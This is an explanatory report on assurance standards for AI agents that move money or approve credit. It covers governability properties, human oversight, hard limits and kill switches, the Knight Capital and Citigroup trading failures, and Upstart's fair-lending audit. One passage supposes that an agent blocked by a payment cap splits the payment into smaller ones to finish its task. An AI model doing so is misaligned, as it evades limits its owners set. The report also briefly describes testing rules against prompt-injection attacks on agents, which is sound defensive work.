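# Minimum assurance standards for AI systems that move money, approve credit or trigger operational actions

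## What makes an AI system governable

AI governance is how people keep control of the AI systems they are responsible for. For a long time, most of these systems produced a score, a forecast or a text, and a person decided what to do with it. Many newer systems also act on their output, by sending payments, granting or refusing credit, deleting records or changing the settings of a plant. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as payment interfaces, databases or websites. Banks, supervisors and insurers are now working out what an agent's owner and outside checkers must be able to do before the agent is allowed to act.

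A hypothetical lender runs an AI agent that reads loan applications, approves loans of up to $5,000, sends the money, and can freeze a customer's account on suspicion of fraud. The figures about the lender below are also invented.

### Advising and acting

The lender's older credit model only scored applicants, and a loan officer made the decision, so a bad score did no harm until a person relied on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own name, distinguishes agents from advisory models on this point. When a model only gives an estimate, there is usually time to review it and a chance to reverse the decision before an error causes a loss. An agent's output is already an action, so assessors need to measure how irreversible and far-reaching that action is.

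They rework the standard banking formula for expected credit loss into one for expected harm:

expected harm = P × S × B

P is the probability of a harmful action, S is the severity of the harm and B is its reach. The probability is P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps. Suppose one loan decision in 10,000 goes badly wrong. An officer who makes 20 decisions a day has a 0.2% chance of a bad one that day. An agent with the same error rate that makes 5,000 decisions has a chance of about 39%, only because it makes more decisions.

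Severity is the size of the harm times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm multiplied by the share that the owner can then repair. If the lender notices 90% of wrong payments and recovers 80% of the money in those cases, ψ is 0.72, and a wrong $5,000 payment costs $1,400 on average. If the recipient has already emptied the account, the repairable share is zero, so ψ is zero and the lender loses the full $5,000 however good its detection is. A transfer that settles in seconds is also harder to repair because there is little time to recall it.

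Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which is false for a lender whose officer approves each payment beforehand. They call their numbers illustrative and warn that treating the factors as independent gives overly optimistic results, because the factors tend to rise together.

The formula does not include the model's sophistication. The OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, likewise tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it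 do, and autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A loan agent that follows a rigid script has little autonomy, but it can still empty the lender's account if it has write access to the payment system.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly undoing an action: somebody must have recorded the prior state in full, the actor must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An agent can lift an account freeze with one command, but if the customer's rent payment bounced in the meantime, the landlord has already acted on the freeze. A log of the account's earlier state meets only the first condition and cannot fix this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore argues that "undo" should describe consequences and not just commands, and that the less repairable an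 action is, the more evidence and independent review it deserves beforehand.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes and put 21.5% in the least reversible one. The figures are compatible because the first counts actions taken and the second counts tools available. Neither provides much evidence about lending. Almost half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, an AI model classified the calls, and the company notes that a single rare error can have significant consequences.

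### Governability and the four properties under it

Governability is the degree to which the people responsible for a system can know what it does, correct it and stop it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists "governable" as one of five principles. The principle calls for systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO's 2021 AI strategy uses much the same wording and adds a requirement for appropriate interaction between people and machines. Its revised strategy keeps the principle.

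Both definitions rely on noticing a problem and switching the system off. Governing the loan agent takes more than that. Switching it off at noon does not recover the money it sent at eleven or show the lender whether it is safe to switch on again at one. A lender may also act too late, as the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), kill switches (tested means of halting a system's actions at once) and rollbacks might fail altogether against agents that take irreversible actions. Knowing, correcting and stopping depend on four separate properties, and an agent can have any three without the fourth.

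A system is measurable if a tester can establish how often it goes wrong and how badly, and a second tester would get the same figures. The lender first has to define an error. A payment to the wrong account is clearly an error, but a wrong refusal is harder to identify because an applicant who never got a loan never had the chance to repay it. The lender then needs test cases with known answers and a count of all decisions, including routine ones. The playbook of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a question about what testing an organisation has done to find errors and limitations, including adversarial and stress tests. Without this work, the lender could log every decision, catch odd payments within a minute and rerun any case, but still not know whether its agent wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty or one in five.

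Even sorting actions by risk can fail this test. When Waghmare and Sufi checked their own draft classes, the reviewer's rating matched the draft in 75 of 148 cases and was higher in 67. The reviewer was one of the two and mostly approved an AI system's suggestions, so the exercise measures neither accuracy nor independent agreement. It does suggest that "reversible" needs a tighter definition before two testers will apply it consistently.

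An outsider who arrives months later has a different need: to establish what the agent did, on what inputs and by whose authority. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and it depends on trustworthy records. An audit is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, in the definition given in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), and auditability consists of the design features and processes that enable one. For a single loan the record would hold:

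- the application as the agent received it
- the model version and the instructions in force
- every tool call and the response to it
- the permission under which the agent paid, and the person who granted it

Teams must design the versioning and the record of sources into the system because they cannot add them later, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). If the lender did not store the instructions in March, it cannot recover them in June. How the lender stores its records matters as much as what they contain. If its engineers can edit the logs, a customer who disputes a freeze has to take their word for what happened, even if they measure errors well, monitor closely and fix every fault. That customer also needs a way to raise the dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes an identifier for each action, so that people can challenge a decision without access to the company's internal systems.

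A system is monitorable if harmful behaviour shows up in observable signals soon enough for someone to intervene. The lender might watch the total sent per hour, the number of freezes and the share of payments going to newly opened accounts, with a threshold for each and a person on duty who has the authority to act. If the agent sends a $3,000 loan every ten seconds and staff take fifteen minutes to respond to an alert, it will send $270,000 in the meantime. An agent is unmonitorable if nobody looks at its records until the next morning, even if those records are complete, its error rate is known and its faults are easy to reproduce.

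Some signals appear only in a sequence of actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which agents had met malicious instructions, and in 29 of them could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have held 18 of those actions for approval. A rule that also tracked what the agent had read earlier in the session would have held all 29, with nine extra approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All eleven additional catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result is a better guide to where to look than to how many attacks such a rule would stop.

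Debuggability is the ability to reproduce a failure, trace it to its cause and show that the repair worked. The main tool is replay, which means running a recorded case again with the same inputs, tool responses and model version to see whether the same decision results. The lender therefore has to keep old model versions runnable, or have a contract that requires its supplier to do so. Suppose the agent approves forty loans to one fraud ring. The alert arrives in two minutes, the log is complete and the error rate is known, but the supplier has retired the model version that made the decisions. The lender cannot replay the cases to find out why the agent approved the loans. It can add a rule against that particular ring, but it cannot show that the rule fixes the underlying fault.

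### Where the human stands

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains how the OCC distinguishes two basic ways for people to supervise an agent ("super intelligence" is the framework's term for AI). Human-in-the-loop means a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means a person watches the system as it acts and has the authority and practical means to intervene. Many arrangements combine the two. IMDA describes one in which the agent works alone but asks for approval at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

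As users gain experience, they tend to move from approving each action to monitoring the system and interrupting it when needed. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, not a loss of vigilance. That is plausible for code, where the user can usually undo a bad edit, but an interruption just after a loan payment has settled is much less useful.

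Approval becomes close to automatic when an officer clears 400 loans an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each. IMDA calls the underlying tendency to trust the machine "automation bias", and suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. Approval can also be unfair to the overseer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented. The paper proposes holding only the risky action and whatever depends on it while the agent continues with the rest. For the lender, that would mean reserving the officer's attention for large payments and freezes.

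### Policy, evidence and assurance

A policy records what an owner intends. The lender's policy might be that the agent never pays out more than $5,000 on one loan. Evidence is something another person can check, such as a dated record showing that the payment software rejected a tester's order for $5,001. Assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the builder, that a system meets stated requirements. Validation, which is narrower, is an independent test of whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use. The lender's credit model could pass validation even if the payment software had no limit.

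Official documents have been stronger on intentions than on evidence. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* distinguishes principles, which describe the outcomes a system must achieve, from assurance mechanisms and technical standards, which help organisations work out how to achieve them. Widely used frameworks such as NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly specify policies, processes and documentation, although the governance part of the NIST playbook also tells organisations to test their incident response plans. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats the evidence behind such policies and processes as a separate matter that still needs to be specified. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) also note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few evaluation resources address both how an organisation builds a system and what results it produces.

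The Pentagon, which adopted "governable" as an AI principle in 2020, shows how far practice can fall behind principle. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, says the department set out 64 lines of effort to put its principles into practice and had 378 reported AI uses by February 2026. At that time, the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials concede that projects do not always closely follow the guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Any given system may still have an off switch, but few people were in a position to find out whether it did.

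### Who does the checking

Nagaraj and Lee take a good test from bank supervision: a checker should be skilled enough to spot flaws, have a reason to search for them, and carry enough weight to get them fixed, though none does well on all three.

The lender's own second team, separate from the builders, knows the system and has full access to it, but answers to the same management, which may want the agent deployed quickly. An outside auditor is more independent, though the lender usually pays for the audit, and the auditor needs criteria to audit against. For the most advanced AI systems, there are no universally accepted or sufficiently granular criteria yet, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Software can gather evidence automatically, but its output is only an input to an audit, according to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), and someone independent still has to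 set the scope and check that problems are fixed. A supervisor has the most influence, because it can demand records and penalise the lender, but it has many firms to examine and few people who understand agents.

An insurer has the clearest incentive, since it pays when the agent fails. It will care less about harms that never become claims, such as when the agent rejects a creditworthy applicant who never learns why. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that the board's proposed practices are clear as principles but would be easier to act on with examples of the evidence expected. The complaint is fair, although AIUC has a commercial interest in such evidence.

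### How exact a minimum standard can be

A minimum standard is a set of requirements that a system must meet before it may act. If the requirements are vague, no one can check whether the system meets them. For example, the Australian Government's technical standard for AI lists "Provide end-to-end auditability" as a required criterion. An auditor with only that line would not know which of a lender's records to ask for, or how long the lender should have kept them.

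Detailed rules create other problems. A rule that names a log format or a type of model goes out of date within a product cycle or two, and a long list of duties burdens the agent that sorts the lender's mail as much as the one that sends its money. Oversight is also expensive, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that it can cancel the benefit of using an autonomous agent.

Crude categories can be too lax for some tools and too strict for others. Under a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, a tool's maker can attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own finer classes for 481 tools. If approval were required for their middle class and above, relying on the hints would let through 20 tools that the finer scheme holds for approval, and hold 41 that it lets through. Their classes are draft judgments, so these disagreements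 are not proven errors. Where the finer classes are right, though, a lender relying on the hints would either let an action run without the approval it needs or require an approval it doesn't need.

A standard can specify a result and a test, and leave the engineering open. For example, it could require that a person on duty can halt all outgoing payments within sixty seconds, and that the lender demonstrates this every quarter. This rule would apply to a loan agent whatever model it runs on, but not to an agent that sorts the post. An examiner can check it by timing the halt. Someone still has to justify the sixty-second limit, and the right figure depends on how much money the agent can send in a minute.

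## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading system stopped too late

On 1 August 2012 a trading system at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The system was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI, but this is the best documented failure of a system moving money on its own, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it and published its findings. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the failure step by step. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

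### How the failure happened

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. The router had a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If the function were switched on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

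In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme that would start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new router code to replace Power Peg, and reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on. An order carrying the flag would run the new code on updated servers and Power Peg on any others. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

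At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it had no connection for sending that information to the router.

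Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account at the opening. Their monitoring tool showed only completed trades, raised no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and lagged when volume was high. The account also collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these had come from. Knight had no incident playbook, and its technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made matters worse because flagged orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

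The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, which it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices.

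### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. More generally, the damage from a runaway system has an upper bound:

loss ≤ the lower of r × (d + s) and H

Here r is the rate of loss, d is the time it takes to detect the problem, s is the time it takes to stop the system once someone has noticed, and H is the hard limit, meaning a cap that software enforces and the system itself cannot change. For a true upper bound, r has to be the fastest rate at which the system can lose money. With Knight's average rate the formula gives only an estimate:

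| Time to detect and stop | No hard limit | Loss limit of $100 million | Loss limit of $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $51 million | $25 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Stopping the router within five minutes would have saved roughly $409 million. A $25 million limit would have saved $435 million even if nobody had been monitoring trading that morning. Someone who understood the 8:01 emails could have prevented the whole loss.

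The average is illustrative because part of the loss came from unwinding the positions after the orders had stopped. The rate was also probably not constant, since the failed repair spread the problem to more servers. The first five minutes may well have cost less than $51 million.

A limit on losses is also awkward to enforce, because the loss depends on prices that keep moving. A limit on position size is simpler, and Knight had set one of $2 million for the account that accumulated the unwanted positions on 1 August. Those positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so they would have reached the limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. One of its trading groups did have strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, so the firm evidently knew how to build such a control.

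Knight's position limits also ignored orders already sent but not yet filled. If a limit counts only completed trades, any orders pending when it trips can still go through.

### The rule Knight was already under

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or that give customers such access. The rule had applied to Knight in full since November 2011.

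The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take the firm or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, exceeds set limits on price or size, or looks like a duplicate. These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker cannot rely on limits that its customer sets. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule sets no dollar figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds, which must be "appropriate".

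Knight's staff believed the firm complied with the rule. Their first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC held that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

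The rule was part of the problem because it required only Knight's own employees to review or certify the controls, and didn't require anyone outside the firm to test them. A single test order that would have taken the account past $2 million could have shown that the limit didn't block orders.

Under the settlement, Knight had to pay a $12 million penalty, about what it had lost on average every 70 seconds during the incident, and hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. It could not dismiss the consultant without the regulator's approval, or give the consultant other work for two years afterwards. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first enforcement action under the rule.

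### The European rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is much more specific about how a firm should run trading algorithms, and several of its requirements match what went wrong at Knight:

- **Changes:** The firm must test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. A designated person must authorise each deployment or substantial update, and the firm must record who made each material change, who approved it and when.
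- **Repetition:** After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Such a throttle is aimed squarely at a fault like Power Peg's.
- **Limits:** Caps on the price, value and volume of orders must block an order before it reaches the market, and the firm must count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends it.
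- **Alerts:** The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Both the trader and a risk function that does not report to the trader must watch the activity.

The regulation also requires a kill switch ("kill functionality"). A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each one. These capabilities would have helped Knight stop its system sooner. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, so it has to plan the shutdown in advance.

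The firm's risk managers must assess the whole arrangement once a year and write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This is much more thorough than a chief executive's signature, though the firm is still assessing itself.

ESMA, the EU's securities markets supervisor, helped national regulators review these controls in 2024 and found that most firms had them, but that practices often diverged and were not always robust. The non-binding guidance that followed, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), defines a hard block as one that no trader or trading desk can override. Traders must also not be able to get round it by slicing a large order into small ones. ESMA also expects firms to check for an algorithm stuck in a loop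 by comparing the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order, which Knight's router did not do.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

On the morning of 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, and created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what each control did with it:

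| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation and lost $48 million. The hard blocks and automatic suspensions kept the damage from being far larger. The algorithm also slowed the losses because it was spreading the sales over the whole day.

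The warnings did not stop the trader. A single pop-up listed 711 of them, 18 lines at a time, and the trader overrode every one that could be overridden without scrolling down. The most important warning, about the total value of the basket, said only that market data was missing. Because of the missing data, the software also used −1 as the price, so the field that the trader used as a check showed −58 million, close enough to the number the trader expected. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that showed the true remaining value, about $196 billion.

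The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. That desk checked the newswires to find out why European markets were falling. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's supervisor of banks and large investment firms. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

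A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup had used one on its New York desk since 2013 but had never extended it to London. London's existing limits were badly set. The cap on a single order was $2 billion, and in March 2020 staff had raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15% because of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed that setting afterwards. Within eleven days of the incident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on baskets, cut the single-order cap to $250 million and returned the price setting to 5%.

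The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA also criticised it for testing its systems separately and never following an order through all of them. In another part of the equities business, traders had changed a maximum-value setting 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required, so the setting did not work as a firm limit.

### What carries over to AI agents

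Hard limits carry over most directly to AI agents. A cap at the point of payment works regardless of why a payment is wrong, so it is as useful against an AI agent's misjudgement as against old code or a typing error. If the hypothetical lender's agent sends a $3,000 loan every ten seconds, a cap of $100,000 an hour would stop it after 33 loans, in five and a half minutes. But a lender that normally pays out $300,000 an hour could not use that cap. It would have to respond faster or set narrower caps, for example on payments to newly opened accounts.

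The ban on slicing probably matters more for agents than for traders. If the software rejects a $6,000 payment, an agent may send two payments of $3,000 because that completes its task, so the cap has to cover both each payment and the total sent to each recipient over a period.

Knight's failed repair shows why a kill switch should disconnect a system from the market before engineers try to fix it. Going back to an earlier version of the software is a repair that can go wrong, and disconnecting first would have given Knight's engineers time to think. ESMA expects a firm that uses a supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. A lender whose agent runs on another company's model can do this by revoking the agent's access to the payment system.

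Other lessons carry over less well, because a trading system affects the outside world only through orders. Each order has a price and a quantity, so a few numerical checks at one gate cover them all. Some trading firms already use AI to generate signals for conventional software to trade on, and the same gate works for those systems.

An agent with several tools has no such gate unless its owner builds one. It can choose actions that nobody listed, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a minor error early in a sequence of steps can cascade into high-impact actions. The lender's agent can freeze an account, which a dollar cap doesn't limit because the action has no dollar value. If the agent also has a web browser or write access to a database, it may do harm by a route that no limit covers. The safeguards the paper describes include permission gates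 and giving an agent only the access it needs. An owner can go further and allow only listed actions, but then loses some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

Testing also offers less protection for an AI agent than it would have for Knight's system. A retest in 2005 could have revealed Power Peg's fault, since the same flag ran the same code every time. An agent may act differently on identical inputs, so one successful test is weak evidence that it will act correctly again.

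Losses may also be harder to recover. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions it had built up, because it could close them by trading, whereas a lender that pays a fraudster may get nothing back.

The time to detect is the hardest term in the formula to control. Knight's error was enormous and visible within minutes, whereas an agent's bad decisions can look like ordinary business. Suppose the lender pays out $300,000 an hour for eight hours a day, and 2% goes to fraudsters. No hourly cap would trip, because the totals look normal. If the first sign of trouble is a missed repayment 30 days later, the lender will have lost about $1.4 million by then.

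## Upstart, 2020 to 2024: measuring discrimination in automated lending

One refusal can't show whether a credit model refuses Black applicants more often than it needs to, so a checker has to compare thousands of decisions. Outsiders rarely get the data to do this, but Upstart is an exception. Its machine-learning model decides who can get a personal loan from its partner banks in the US, and at what price. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examined the model and published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, the first in 2021.

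### How outsiders got access

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, published loan quotes it had requested from Upstart's website for an imaginary 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that its model and the credit report behind the quotes had changed during the two and a half months of testing, and that these changes explained about half of the differences. SBPC disputed this.

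At the time, Upstart sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their students' average admission-test scores. Over 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. After SBPC, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) and several senators objected, Upstart grouped colleges by graduates' incomes instead. It adjusted those incomes so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the rest. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so it did not measure how much the change helped.

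Under LDF's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Relman Colfax got loan-level data and as much detail about the algorithm as it judged necessary for its tests, but Upstart did not have to hand over source code beyond that. LDF and SBPC got confidential reports with the test results and had two weeks to comment on each. The public got the general findings and recommendations without Upstart's scores, so outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce the figures.

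Upstart paid up to $1.75 million for Relman Colfax's work. The firm's fee could not depend on its results, Upstart could dismiss it only for good cause, and the firm had the final say on its reports. LDF and SBPC promised not to sue Upstart under the fair lending laws while the agreement lasted. Upstart promised to adopt the firm's recommendations, but if it refused, the two groups' only remedy was to end the agreement, which would restore their right to sue.

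| Report | Main findings |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Legal and historical background, with no test results |
| November 2021 | A gap in approval rates for Black applicants, large enough to require a search for alternatives; no sign that any single input stood in for race or national origin |
| September 2022 | The same gap in newer data; an alternative model that would probably have reduced it; no sign that any single input stood in for sex or age |
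| March 2024 | Upstart had adopted nearly all the recommendations, but the parties could not agree on how accurate an alternative must be |

The law forbids a credit model from using race or a close proxy for it, which is a variable that predicts repayment largely because it tracks race. Relman Colfax could test only single inputs, so it could not rule out that the machine-learning model was combining harmless-looking inputs into something that tracks race.

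A model without proxies can still have a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule disadvantages one group. When the examination began, regulators treated such a rule as illegal if it served no legitimate business need, or if a less discriminatory alternative could reasonably serve that need equally well. Most of the testing concerned disparate impact.

### Estimating race

Outside the mortgage market, US lenders usually do not know an applicant's race. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) describes how the firm used estimates based on surname and address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

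P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group that lives in that neighbourhood. The tester multiplies them for each group, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. A Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 40 × 3 = 120 for Black and 60 × 1 = 60 for white, so the applicant has a 120/180, or 67%, chance of being Black. Relman Colfax counted such an applicant as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one, instead of assigning each person to the most likely group.

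These estimates of race are good enough for comparing large groups but unreliable for any individual. They also mix some white applicants' results into the Black approval rate and some Black applicants' results into the white rate, which can make a real gap look smaller. Errors correlated with creditworthiness could make the measured gap too large or too small. The firm did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

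### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, the ratio is 40 ÷ 52 = 0.77. Relman Colfax treated a ratio below 0.90 as "practically significant", meaning large enough to matter in the real world. US employment regulators have a looser rule of thumb, known as four-fifths, with a threshold of 0.80. The rates below are invented:

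| Black approval rate | White approval rate | Ratio | Flagged at 0.80? | Flagged at 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| 44% | 52% | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| 47% | 52% | 0.90 (0.904) | No | No |
| 84% | 96% | 0.88 | No | Yes |

The lender in the second row would have to look for a better model under one threshold and could stop testing under the other. The last row has the same 12-point gap as the first, but its lender passes the four-fifths rule even though it refuses Black applicants four times as often as white ones.

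Relman Colfax justified the stricter threshold by pointing out that a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect fairly precisely, whereas an employer can't easily tell whether a different hiring test would work as well. Searching for an alternative therefore makes sense at smaller gaps in lending than in hiring.

The gap also had to be statistically significant, which for approval rates meant more than two standard deviations from zero. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between 40% and 52% is about 5.4 standard deviations. With 50 in each group it is 1.2, so chance could easily explain it. But with 100,000 in each group, even a gap between 51.5% and 52% is significant, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.99. A standard that relied on statistical significance alone would flag almost any difference at a large lender.

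To compare interest rates, the firm divided the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation across all applicants, and set the threshold at 0.30. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some price disparities, all below the threshold. The firm applied the same measure to the model's risk scores, which Upstart then turned into prices and decisions. The gap in scores for Black applicants was below the threshold in the second report but above it in the third.

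The firm compared approval rates without adjusting for credit history or income. Adjusting for them would have meant assuming that the lender's criteria were justified and that no fairer criteria existed, which were the questions the firm wanted to answer. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

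Upstart had also compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one. It told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, that its model approved 27% more applicants, with increases of 23% to 29% across the groups tested. The Bureau did not replicate the analysis. Even if the figures are right, they are compatible with Relman Colfax's finding, because the ratio between Black and white applicants' approval rates stays the same if both rise by a quarter.

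### The search for a less discriminatory model

Relman Colfax built a facsimile of Upstart's model and used it to try many combinations of input variables. For each combination, it adjusted the training settings, retrained the model, and measured accuracy and disparities. Any promising model then had to produce similar results in Upstart's own systems.

An acceptable alternative had to pass ordinary validation. It could not create a significant disparity for another group, worsen an existing one, or become meaningfully less accurate for one group. In a hypothetical case from the second report, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any deterioration would reject the new model, but the 0.90 threshold allows it because the ratio for women stays well above that level.

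The hardest condition was that the alternative's accuracy must not be "meaningfully worse". Relman Colfax's third report (2022) measures accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which combines the risks that borrowers default or repay early, and a lower score is better. Upstart trained its model on part of its data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different parts held out. Relman Colfax used the scores from five such tests to calculate that the average had a standard error of 10 points. Relman Colfax proposed treating any alternative within 10 points of the current model's average as accurate enough. If the test data resemble future applicants, the current model's average has about a 68% chance of falling within that range.

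Two of the many candidates were worth a closer look:

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved more, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 was within the range, but Model 4 was not. The profit estimates assume that the current model predicts every borrower correctly, which biases the comparison against any alternative. They also leave out people the current model rejects who would have repaid. In a separate test of default prediction alone, Model 2 did as well as the current model.

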